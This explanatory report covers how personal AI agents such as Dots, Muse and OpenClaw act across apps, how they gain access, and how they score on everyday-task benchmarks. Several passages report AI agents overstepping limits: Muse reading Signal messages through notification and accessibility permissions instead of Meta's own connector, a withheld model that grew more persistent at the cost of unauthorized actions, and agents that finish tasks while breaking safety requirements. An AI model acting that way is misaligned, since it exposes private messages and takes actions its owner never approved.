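# Reliability and limits of personal AI agents that act across apps

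## What a personal assistant agent is and how it carries out a task

A personal assistant agent ("agent" for short) is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf in their own accounts and applications. It can read the person's email, calendar and messages, send replies, move appointments and make payments. One request often requires it to use several applications. In 2026, large technology companies began offering such agents to the general public, and many of the uses they advertise are errands. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a TV its owner bought a few weeks earlier, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

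A chatbot, by contrast, produces text that the user must act on. If a user asks for help rescheduling a dinner, a chatbot will draft a message to the friend, but the user still has to send it, contact the restaurant and update the calendar. Meta made the same distinction when it launched its agent, Muse. As The Next Web reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences between sessions, and makes unprompted suggestions.

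The same product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT began by answering questions, then took on long-running jobs across apps and files, and later gained agents that work in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Since late October 2026, even the ordinary chatbot has been able to update events in a user's iCloud calendar, on every plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The useful test for reliability is whether the system can change anything outside the conversation, because people have to repair a wrong action and can't just ignore it as they could a wrong answer.

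Software acted in people's accounts long before language models did. An "if this, then that" rule pairs a trigger with an action, such as saving an attachment to a folder whenever the landlord emails one. Someone chooses both in advance, and the software does the same thing each time the trigger occurs. If the landlord starts sending links instead of attachments, the rule can't adapt. An agent might, because a model picks each step during the task, based on the request and the results of earlier steps. This also makes an agent less predictable, since the same request can lead to different steps on different days. Some automations combine the two approaches. In September 2026, OpenAI let users start automations from events in connected apps. The trigger works much as it does in a fixed rule, but the user describes the action in ordinary words and the model works out how to do it.

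### The working loop

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and images and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that runs the operations it requests, returns the results, manages what the model takes in, and enforces limits. The model cannot open a calendar itself, so it produces a request to open one, and the harness carries it out. The agent carries out a task by repeating this loop of requests and results.

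The loop usually starts when the user types or speaks a request, though a timer or an event such as a new email can also start it. The harness then assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier conversations, descriptions of the available operations and, as the task proceeds, the results so far. For example, an agent in ChatGPT starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that the model can consider at one time. Anything the harness leaves out doesn't affect what the model does next. When a long session outgrows the window, a harness may replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

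From this context the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation, such as searching the calendar between 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. on Saturday. Some tool calls reach an application through a connector, a link with defined operations, and others operate the application's screen by clicking and typing. The harness checks that the agent is allowed to make the call, runs it, and adds the result to the context. The result might be a list of events, an empty list or an error message. The model then produces its next output from the enlarged context, and the cycle repeats.

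The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or when the user steps in. The closing message may be wrong, because the model generates it from the context, like its other output. Nothing checks a claim such as "I've moved your booking" against the restaurant's records unless the developer builds in a check or the model calls for one.

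The harness can make a large difference to how well a model performs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with an enhanced harness and 66% with the benchmark's standard one. ARC-AGI-3 involves no email or calendars, so there is no reason to expect a gap of that size on errands. But success rates in general describe a model and a harness together, so two products that share a model can perform quite differently.

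An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw and did in one attempt at a task. Researchers read trajectories to find out where an attempt went wrong, which the outcome alone often doesn't reveal. Users tend to get a less detailed record. Meta, in *Introducing Muse* (2026), promised "a complete audit trail" of what the agent has done and plans to do, and the owner of an OpenAI agent can view its recent activity. A list of actions will show that the agent sent a message, but it may not show which email the agent misread beforehand.

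The harness can also pause a tool call and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The choices vary with the action and the account, but OpenAI lists four: deny, allow once, allow this and future low-risk actions on the same connected account, or always allow. The last two also cover future actions, so one approval can let the agent act months later without asking again.

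### An example: moving a dinner

Suppose Ana has booked a table for two on Thursday at 7:30 for dinner with her friend Ben. Ben writes in their chat that he can no longer make Thursday but is free on Friday and Saturday evenings. Ana tells her agent, "Move my dinner with Ben to a night that works for both of us."

The agent searches the chat and finds Ben's message. It checks Ana's calendar, which shows a clinic appointment on Friday evening and nothing on Saturday. It opens the restaurant's booking page and finds a table for two on Saturday at 8. It changes the booking, moves the calendar entry, and writes to Ben: "Saturday at 8, same place."

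| Step | What it does | Can Ana undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chat with Ben | Only reads | Nothing to undo |
| Check the calendar | Only reads | Nothing to undo |
| Look up free tables | Only reads | Nothing to undo |
| Change the booking | Changes the restaurant's records | Only while the Thursday table is still free |
| Move the calendar entry | Changes Ana's calendar | Yes |
| Message Ben | Changes what Ben knows and plans | No, though she can send a correction |

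The steps that only read information change nothing on their own, but a mistake in one, such as a misread date, will make every later step wrong. The other three steps differ in how easily Ana can undo them. She can change her calendar back herself. Restoring the booking depends on the restaurant, which may give the Thursday table to someone else within minutes. Deleting the message helps little if Ben has already read it and turned down another invitation for Saturday.

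The order of the steps matters too. If the agent messages Ben before it looks for a table, and the restaurant is full on Saturday, the message will be wrong. If the agent changes the booking and then can't reach the chat app, Ana will have a table on Saturday but Ben won't know about it. She may well be worse off than if the agent had never started, particularly if she believes everything is arranged.

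Ana's request also leaves out a lot, such as whether 9:45 or another restaurant would be acceptable, and whether the agent may tell Ben why Friday won't work. A human assistant who knew her would have a fair idea, or would ask. The agent has to work out the answers from its context, or stop and ask her.

When an agent asks for approval depends on the product. Meta has Muse check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Messaging Ben is similar to sending an email, but it is less clear whether moving a booking that costs nothing would count as sensitive. A different limit applies if Ana never asked for anything and the agent noticed Ben's message by itself. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents may do this kind of unsolicited background research, but only with read-only tools, which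 cannot send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Such an agent could suggest Saturday, but any follow-up action would go through a separate check.

### The main products in December 2026

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot runs on its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, with its own browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, an account of his first days with one, found that it began with access to nothing beyond its virtual Linux machine and asked for more as his tasks required it. He could also let it use his Mac, though only one Mac at a time. Each user gets a single dot and, with it, one long conversation that Voorhees could not search. (Grok Bot, a competitor, already lets people run several agents.)

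Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can act without being prompted each time. In an example from Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), a user gives one a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and it flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. The owner defines what the agent may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Lower running costs made this possible. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, but in November OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that use less computing power, so any general statement about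 how well Dots perform covers more than one model.

Meta announced Muse on September 8, three weeks before Dots. It too runs in the cloud, on a virtual machine that holds the agent and the user's data, and people talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. For email, the user chooses whether Muse may only read or may also send. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), noted that Meta designed Muse to be more proactive than typical chatbots. Meta's example is Muse suggesting a menu for a dinner party without being asked. Meta launched it in the US, on phones and on the web. Most of what it does is free, and heavier users can pay for a subscription.

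OpenClaw is open-source software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in late 2025 under another name. People install it on a machine they control, often a spare home computer or a rented server, choose which company's model it uses, and message it through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can also act unprompted, because a timer starts it at intervals to check whether anything needs attention. The person who installs it decides how much of the machine it can reach and what limits apply. OpenAI and Meta make those decisions for their own customers.

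Google competes with these products through Gemini Spark, and Forlini counts a similar agent from the startup Instinct among the rivals of Dots.

### Capability and reliability

OpenAI told reporters in a briefing quoted by Forlini that, before opening Dots to more subscribers, it worked with its Pro users to make the product "even more reliable [and] more capable". An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at all, which a single success is enough to show, while a reliable agent does the task every time and within the bounds the user has set.

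An agent that reschedules dinners correctly nine times out of ten can clearly do the task, but someone who gave it one such errand a week would still face about five failures a year, with no way of knowing in advance which ones. That success rate is fine for restaurant suggestions, but probably not for messages sent under the user's name.

Companies' own figures do not always measure how reliable an agent is. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced LifeVal, an evaluation built from everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. One result OpenAI has reported from it is that GPT-6.2 Sol, its newer model, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. That matters a great deal for who can afford an agent, but it does not show how often the agent will get a grocery order wrong.

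An agent can break its bounds and still finish the job, which makes the breach easy to overlook. Suppose Ana's agent moves the dinner to Saturday and tells Ben that she has a clinic appointment on Friday. The booking and the calendar are right, and Ben knows when to turn up, so a test that checked only those three things would record a success despite the disclosure. An agent that gets better at finishing tasks also doesn't always get better at staying within its bounds. The day before it announced Dots, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. TechSpot reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions. A more persistent agent will finish more errands, but when the usual route is blocked, it is also more likely to try one that its owner would have refused.

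## How agents get access to other applications

To move one dinner, Ana's agent needed access to a chat, a calendar and a restaurant's booking page, possibly by a different route for each. An agent can use a connector, the application's screen, or permissions that a phone or computer has given the agent's own app, such as permission to read notifications. Many products combine these routes. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes an agent that links to Slack, email and calendars through plugins, opens websites in a built-in browser and, on a desktop computer, clicks and types in the user's other programs. The route affects how much the agent can see, how narrowly the user can limit its access, and how that access can fail.

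### Connectors

Most large online services have an interface that other software can use through named operations, such as "list events" or "create event", instead of pages and buttons. A connector offers some of these operations to the model as tools, each with a short description of what it does and which inputs it takes. A tool for creating calendar events might require a title, start time and end time, and optionally accept a location and a list of guests.

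Users usually grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. Suppose Ana connects her Google calendar. Her agent's app sends her to Google's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it is requesting, called scopes. Google checks who she is and shows her the scopes in plain language. If she agrees, Google sends the agent's service a one-time code, which the service exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. The harness attaches the token to every call it makes to the calendar. The token typically expires after about an hour, but a second, longer-lived token lets the service get new ones without asking Ana again. She can revoke access in her Google account at any time.

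Google rejects any call that falls outside the scopes, so an agent with a read-only token can't delete an event even if the model mistakenly tries to. But scopes are coarse. Google Calendar has one that shows only when a person is busy, one for reading events, and one for reading and editing them, but none that lets an app create events without also letting it delete them. In Gmail, the usual scope for writing drafts also permits sending, and no scope covers only the emails from a single sender, such as Ana's landlord.

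Developers can narrow access further by leaving the delete operation out of the connector, or by having the harness ask for approval before deleting. OpenAI also lets administrators of business accounts restrict sensitive actions in the systems that ChatGPT Work connects to. These limits work only if the agent company's software enforces them, because the token would still allow the action.

Until late 2024, developers generally had to build a separate connector for each pairing of an agent and an application, so connecting ten agents to a hundred applications could take a thousand connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, reduces this to one program per application, called an MCP server, that any compatible agent can use. MCP standardizes how the agent's harness and the server communicate. The harness requests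 a list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and inputs in a fixed format. To use a tool, the harness sends its name and the inputs, and the server returns a result or an error. For servers on the internet, MCP also specifies how an agent should get access through OAuth.

Under MCP, each developer decides which tools a server offers and how to describe them. Two calendar servers can offer different operations, and one may leave the model to guess whether a date puts the day or the month first. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, which helps a harness decide when to ask the user for approval. But the label may be wrong, and the MCP specification warns developers not to rely on labels from servers they don't trust.

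Connectors often lack an operation the agent needs. A calendar connector might let the agent create and delete events but not change one date in a weekly series. The agent can then tell the user it can't make the change, or it can try a workaround. For example, it could delete the series and create a new one with the right dates, but this would lose every guest's reply.

Results can also be too large. A search for "dinner" in ten years of email may match thousands of messages. Services usually return these a page at a time, with a marker for fetching the next page, and the harness may shorten the results further to save room in the context window. If the model overlooks the marker, it will treat the first page as the complete result.

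Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context. Connecting 40 applications with 20 operations each gives the model 800 descriptions to choose from, many of them nearly identical. If Ana has connected both her work calendar and her private one, the agent can put the dinner in the wrong calendar without causing an error. Some harnesses let the model search for tools and load only the matches, but the model can't use a tool that the search misses. In ChatGPT Work, the model normally decides which plugin to use, but the user can specify one by typing "@" and the app's name.

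### Computer use

Many applications have no connector, and the restaurant's booking page is probably one of them. An agent can still use these applications through their on-screen interface. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The harness carries out the action with a simulated mouse and keyboard, then takes a new screenshot so the model can see the result and choose the next action. Some harnesses also supply the page's text and buttons in written form, so the model doesn't have to read everything from an image.

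The screen can be on the user's own computer or on one in the cloud. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's machine. When someone tells its built-in assistant to find a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate, as Judge Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a US appeals court ruling. Muse and Dots mostly browse from the cloud.

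An agent that works through the screen can do nearly anything the signed-in user could do, and it sees whatever the page shows. There are no scopes, because the website can't reliably distinguish Ana's clicks from her agent's. Instead, the harness can restrict the agent to approved sites or pause it before a purchase, and some services let a user create a second account with fewer rights. But pausing at the right moment is harder than with a connector. A harness can easily recognize a tool call named "delete event", while with computer use it has to work out from the page that a click at a certain point will delete something.

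Layout changes cause agents less trouble than they caused older automation, which relied on fixed positions or labels and broke when a button moved. An agent can usually find the button again, but it can also pick a similar one by mistake or act on a screenshot taken before the page finished loading. Pop-ups can cover what the agent needs, and long lists can continue below the visible part of the screen.

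Logins are a harder problem. Sessions expire, and a website may see a cloud computer as an unknown device in an unfamiliar city and ask for a second factor, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The agent then has to wait for the user, who may be asleep. An agent that can read the user's texts or email could fetch the code itself, but the code would no longer show that a person was present. Some sites also use puzzles to keep out automated software.

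### Creating one calendar event both ways

Suppose Ana asks her agent to put "Dinner with Ben" in her Google calendar for Saturday at 8 p.m., with Ben as a guest.

| Stage | Through a connector | Through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | The harness attaches the access token | The agent opens the calendar in a signed-in browser |
| Find the day | The model writes the date into the call | The agent moves to the right week and clicks on Saturday |
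| Enter the details | The same call holds the title, times, time zone and guest | The agent types the title, sets both times in menus and picks Ben from a list of suggestions |
| Save | Google creates the event when it receives the call | The agent clicks "Save" and answers a question about emailing the guest |
| Check | Google returns the stored event with its own ID | The agent looks for the event in a new screenshot |

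Creating the event takes one call through the connector but may take a dozen actions on the screen, with a new screenshot to interpret after each. The extra steps allow more mistakes, most of them small. The agent may be looking at next week, choose the wrong Ben from the suggestions, or close the window without saving. A browser on a cloud computer may also show times in another time zone, so 8 p.m. on the screen is not 8 p.m. for Ana.

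The connector avoids most of this, but a call can be valid and still wrong. If the model gives the wrong time zone, Google will store the dinner at the wrong hour and report success. The on-screen calendar prompts the user to choose whether to email guests, but Google's programming interface emails them only if the call requests it, so Ben could be on the guest list and never hear about the dinner.

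The connector also makes it easier to check the result. Google's response contains the exact title, times and guests it stored, while a screenshot may show only a colored block with half a title. Ordinary software can compare the response with the call, although this won't catch a mistake the model made in the call itself.

### Device permissions

Phones and computers use permissions to control what each installed app may do, and a few of these let an app see what is in other apps. On Android, notification access lets an app read and dismiss other apps' notifications and sometimes use their buttons, including "reply". Accessibility functions, which exist to support tools for people with disabilities, such as screen readers, let an app read the text in other apps' windows and press their buttons. Screen capture gives an app a picture of whatever is on the display.

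Permissions such as notification access and accessibility access let an agent work with another app without a connector, and that app's developer may not know the agent is there. These permissions are also hard to limit. Android lets the user exclude individual apps from notification access, but the main switch covers all of them, and a person setting up a new agent may never open the detailed list. Accessibility access generally covers every app on the device. The information the agent receives is often incomplete. A notification may contain only the start of a long message or hide its text altogether, and recent versions of Android withhold one-time login codes from most apps with notification access. Apps can also block screen capture.

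In November 2026 Reuters tested how far Muse could get with such permissions. A Meta employee had complained in an internal post that Muse, running on her personal phone, reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she did not recall letting it use. Reuters described the post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. According to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone it took the text from notifications, and on an Apple laptop it combined the accessibility functions with screenshots. Both times it bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone,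 according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026), probably because Apple has traditionally not let ordinary iPhone apps read other apps' notifications or operate their screens.

Muse read the Signal messages on the recipient's phone, after the phone had decrypted them. It did not break Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between phones. The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results show that it could reach them. Only the employee's post suggests that it did so unprompted, and some of the strange messages that Muse sent to Meta's staff turned out to be invented.

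Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's account of these permissions. On Android, notification access is a general option that users must opt in to. On a Mac, users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a separate settings screen. However, a colleague of the employee who complained found that Muse came with notification access on Android by default. Meta says its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the discrepancy. Even users who grant notification access during setup may well not realize that it includes private messages from apps they never connected.

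On November 16, two days before the Reuters story, Apple set out the tighter controls it had promised in October. Paul links the change to an earlier complaint by an *Inc.* columnist, who accused Muse of reading private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. In a test version of macOS 27.3, Apple is splitting the "Device Control and Data Access" setting in two to make clearer what users are permitting, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). Pandey reported in *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (2026) that the update also brings app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings about Full Disk Access. Full Disk Access lets an app read nearly every file on a Mac, including the stored history of Messages. Apple told developers that this access puts all the data on the computer at risk, according to Technopolis News'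 *Apple reformula controles de segurança do Mac com avanço dos agentes* (2026). Clearer choices should help with the misunderstanding that Meta's reply doesn't address, but a user who wants the agent to be useful may still allow everything.

On November 20, Signal announced that it would block screenshots of messages by default on Apple's and Google's systems, as it had on Windows the year before. The block was aimed mainly at the assistants built into those systems, which read the screen to answer questions, as Smalley explained in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (2026). Users can turn it off. Signal called the protection "incomplete" and urged Apple, Google and Microsoft to give app developers better ways to keep agents out, according to Reuters' *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026). A screenshot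 block would not by itself stop the method that worked on Android, because notifications show the text outside Signal's window. Users can prevent this by setting Signal to leave message text out of its notifications. However, senders can't control the recipient's settings, so Ana's agent may still read Ben's messages to her even if he locks down his own phone.

### Services that refuse agents

A service can block an agent even when the user has given it permission to act. Amazon began blocking Muse from its store on the evening of September 20, 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions of use, which its customers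 had agreed to.

Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personal recommendations on its pages (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. At launch, it had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. That answers the concern that the model might leak a password, but Meta's system still holds the password, which Amazon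 also objected to.

Amazon has a commercial interest in blocking other companies' agents, since it sells through its own pages and has launched agents of its own. It also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

A service can easily block an agent that uses a connector by canceling its tokens. An agent that uses a browser is harder to detect. Browsers send each website a user-agent string, a short piece of text that identifies the software. A site can block agents that identify themselves in this string, but an agent that sends an ordinary browser's string looks much like a person. The site must then rely on less certain signs, such as the network the request comes from or the speed of the clicks.

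Perplexity's decision not to declare its assistant in this way was central to a lawsuit that Amazon filed in November 2025. Amazon argued that the assistant broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's store while the case continued, but the appeals court put the order on hold.

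On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity was, because its servers direct an assistant that acts largely by itself. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Smith, writing for the court, largely accepted Perplexity's view. He reasoned that because Comet runs on the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the customer accesses the store, using the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since only one of the security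 risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

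The ruling gives agents only limited protection. It concerns only what counts as access under the two anti-hacking laws, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means. It may not apply to Muse or Dots, because the court relied on Comet running on the customer's own machine. When Muse shops from Meta's cloud, one of Meta's computers contacts Amazon directly, and the judges expressly left cases with different facts to be decided later.

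Banks are refusing agents too. Ma reported that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents act in customers' accounts. A user may learn of a refusal only in the middle of an errand, for example when the agent has canceled an order at one shop and can't get into another to buy a replacement.

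## How often agents finish tasks that span several applications

In tests built from everyday requests, the best models of late 2026 finish about six tasks in ten on a single attempt. This figure is the full completion rate, which counts a task only if the agent met every requirement. Scores on less personal tests are much higher. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents operate computers, says that several developers have reported that their models beat people on OSWorld-Verified, a test set in ordinary desktop programs. Agents do worse when they have to find the answer in one person's mail, files and appointments.

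### Scores of current models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks, which developers built from groups of similar requests among more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with files that a person might have accumulated, typically nearly 200, including emails, calendar exports, chat logs, receipts and saved web pages. Some are out of date or contradict each other. The agent works with files and tool calls and never has to use a graphical interface. Most tasks have seven or eight requirements, and the agent passes a task only if it meets them all. Slightly more than half of the requirements concern safety, such as leaving private details out of a reply.

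Between November 7 and December 2, 2026, the team tested 19 models in five harnesses. They ran each task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Full completion, all settings | Full completion, highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 66.4% |
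| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 43.1% |

The leading models score so closely that the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another. OpenClaw was one of the five harnesses, but Muse and Dots were not, so the table describes models that such products might use, not the products themselves.

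*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for office work. It gave agents a job for a simulated day, in which work arrived by mail, chat and calendar, and language models played the colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run but only half of them on all three runs.

Averaged over the models, agents in *CoworkerBench* passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent could meet alone with what it had. They passed 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people, such as those on whose approval the agent needed, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something they should have avoided only 10% less often.

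### Partial credit and full completion

The most detailed test of an agent on a personal computer is *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, June 2026), which uses a Linux desktop built for one fictional user, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*. He is signed in to 17 web applications that imitate services such as Gmail, WhatsApp, Uber, DoorDash and Chase. They hold 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food orders, and the records are consistent across applications. For example, his trip to Philadelphia left boarding passes, a rental booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry and messages about it.

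To find realistic tasks, the researchers read 2,749 anonymized descriptions of what people in the OpenClaw community used their agents for. They dropped duplicates and anything the desktop couldn't support, then rewrote the rest to fit Michael's life, ending up with 184 tasks. At least two researchers carried out each task on the desktop to check it.

The agent sees the screen and can click, type, and run commands in a terminal. It gets at most 100 turns, each of which is one call to the model. Another model then checks the screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent met each criterion in a rubric of three to thirteen criteria. Partial credit is the weighted share of criteria met.

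| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% but left something undone or wrong in almost half the tasks, so the score alone can make it seem more reliable than it was. It still earned about 59% of the credit on those tasks on average, as calculated from the two figures in the table.

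Newer models have raised both full completion and partial credit scores, but a gap between the two remains. A copy of the official leaderboard, Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in July, before Anthropic's later models and GPT-6 were released, with 62.0% full completion and 88.8% partial credit. The gap also appears in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use in which several agents interfere with one another. GPT-6 Astra earned an average score of 66.8% but passed only 28.7% of the tasks.

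Full completion can be too strict a measure, however. In one ShellBench task, the agent must find a restaurant where a woman named Zainab can have dinner after work and name the files that settled the budget and timing. It has to notice that a restaurant listed as open has a private party that evening, and that a free table elsewhere is at the wrong branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In another 518, they failed solely because they did not name all the required files.

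Naming the files lets the user check the choice, and the request asked for it. But the full completion rate treats an agent that picks the right restaurant and omits a file name the same as one that books a closed restaurant, and most people would prefer the first. Of the 90 ShellBench tasks that a model grades, 77 have a requirement of this kind, so the overall scores may understate how often current models reach the right decision.

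Counting only completed tasks misses safety violations. In ShellBench, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement broke a safety requirement. The rate was 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 13.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### More applications, fewer finished tasks

In MyPCBench, the rate of full completion fell steeply as tasks involved more applications. Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that needed one application and 36% of those that needed seven or more. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 46% to 14%. GPT-5.5 completed one of the 22 tasks that needed seven or more.

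Partial credit also fell, but at different points for different models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.3% with one application, 63.1% with two or three, and 32.6% with four to six. Opus 4.6 still scored 79.8% with four to six, then dropped to 67.9% with seven or more. Tasks with many applications are also longer and more often involve planning an event or preparing documents, so the number of applications is probably not the only cause of the drop.

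Agents also struggle when they use connectors instead of screens, so the difficulty of handling each new application's layout probably doesn't fully explain the decline. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 173 tasks through simulated connectors to personal applications, including Slack, Instagram, Notion, email and Lark, a workplace platform with chat and calendars. To build the simulations, they sent both valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real connectors and had a model write code that reproduced the responses. The simulated Lark connector correctly accepted or rejected 47 of 50 calls in a check.

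The researchers divided each task into checkpoints, such as finding a colleague's account or creating a meeting, and scored each one. They also left out details that the agent could look up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 38.7% of checkpoints, followed by GPT-5 with 37.0%. Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on only about one task in ten, and GPT-5 on about one in fourteen. Both models are more than a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. They do show that connectors alone were not enough for agents to finish these tasks reliably.

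The two leading models did worst on tasks that mixed arbitrary applications, where each scored 12.5%. Results in that category are unreliable, though, because two weaker models, o3 and Grok 4, scored 37.5% on it, well above their averages. Among tasks confined to one personal application, the leaders scored lowest on note and document tools such as Notion, at about 20%, compared with roughly 45% on email. The researchers attribute this to long documents, which fill the context window and are hard to navigate and edit.

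Agents can also have too many tools to choose from. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the connectors a task needed, its score for correct operations rose from 29% to 46%. But its checkpoint score hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on operations, so offering fewer tools does not reliably help.

### Which kinds of task are hardest

Jang and colleagues also sorted their tasks by what each one required the agent to do with Michael's data. The table shows the partial-credit score for each type, with an example.

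| Type of task | Tasks | Example | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded action | 64 | Send a friend $100 with a memo | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.0% |
| Inferring a pattern | 11 | Work out his usual tip on food deliveries | 94.7% | 59.1% | 54.4% |
| Looking up a fact | 13 | Find his airline loyalty tier | 83.8% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| Reconciling sources | 25 | Check whether he can afford two booked trips | 76.1% | 57.7% | 47.8% |
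| Totals and reports | 23 | Rank the people he sends money to | 81.9% | 34.5% | 41.9% |
| Coordinating several steps | 48 | Revive a fan club by drafting invitations and booking an event | 76.6% | 32.5% | 38.1% |

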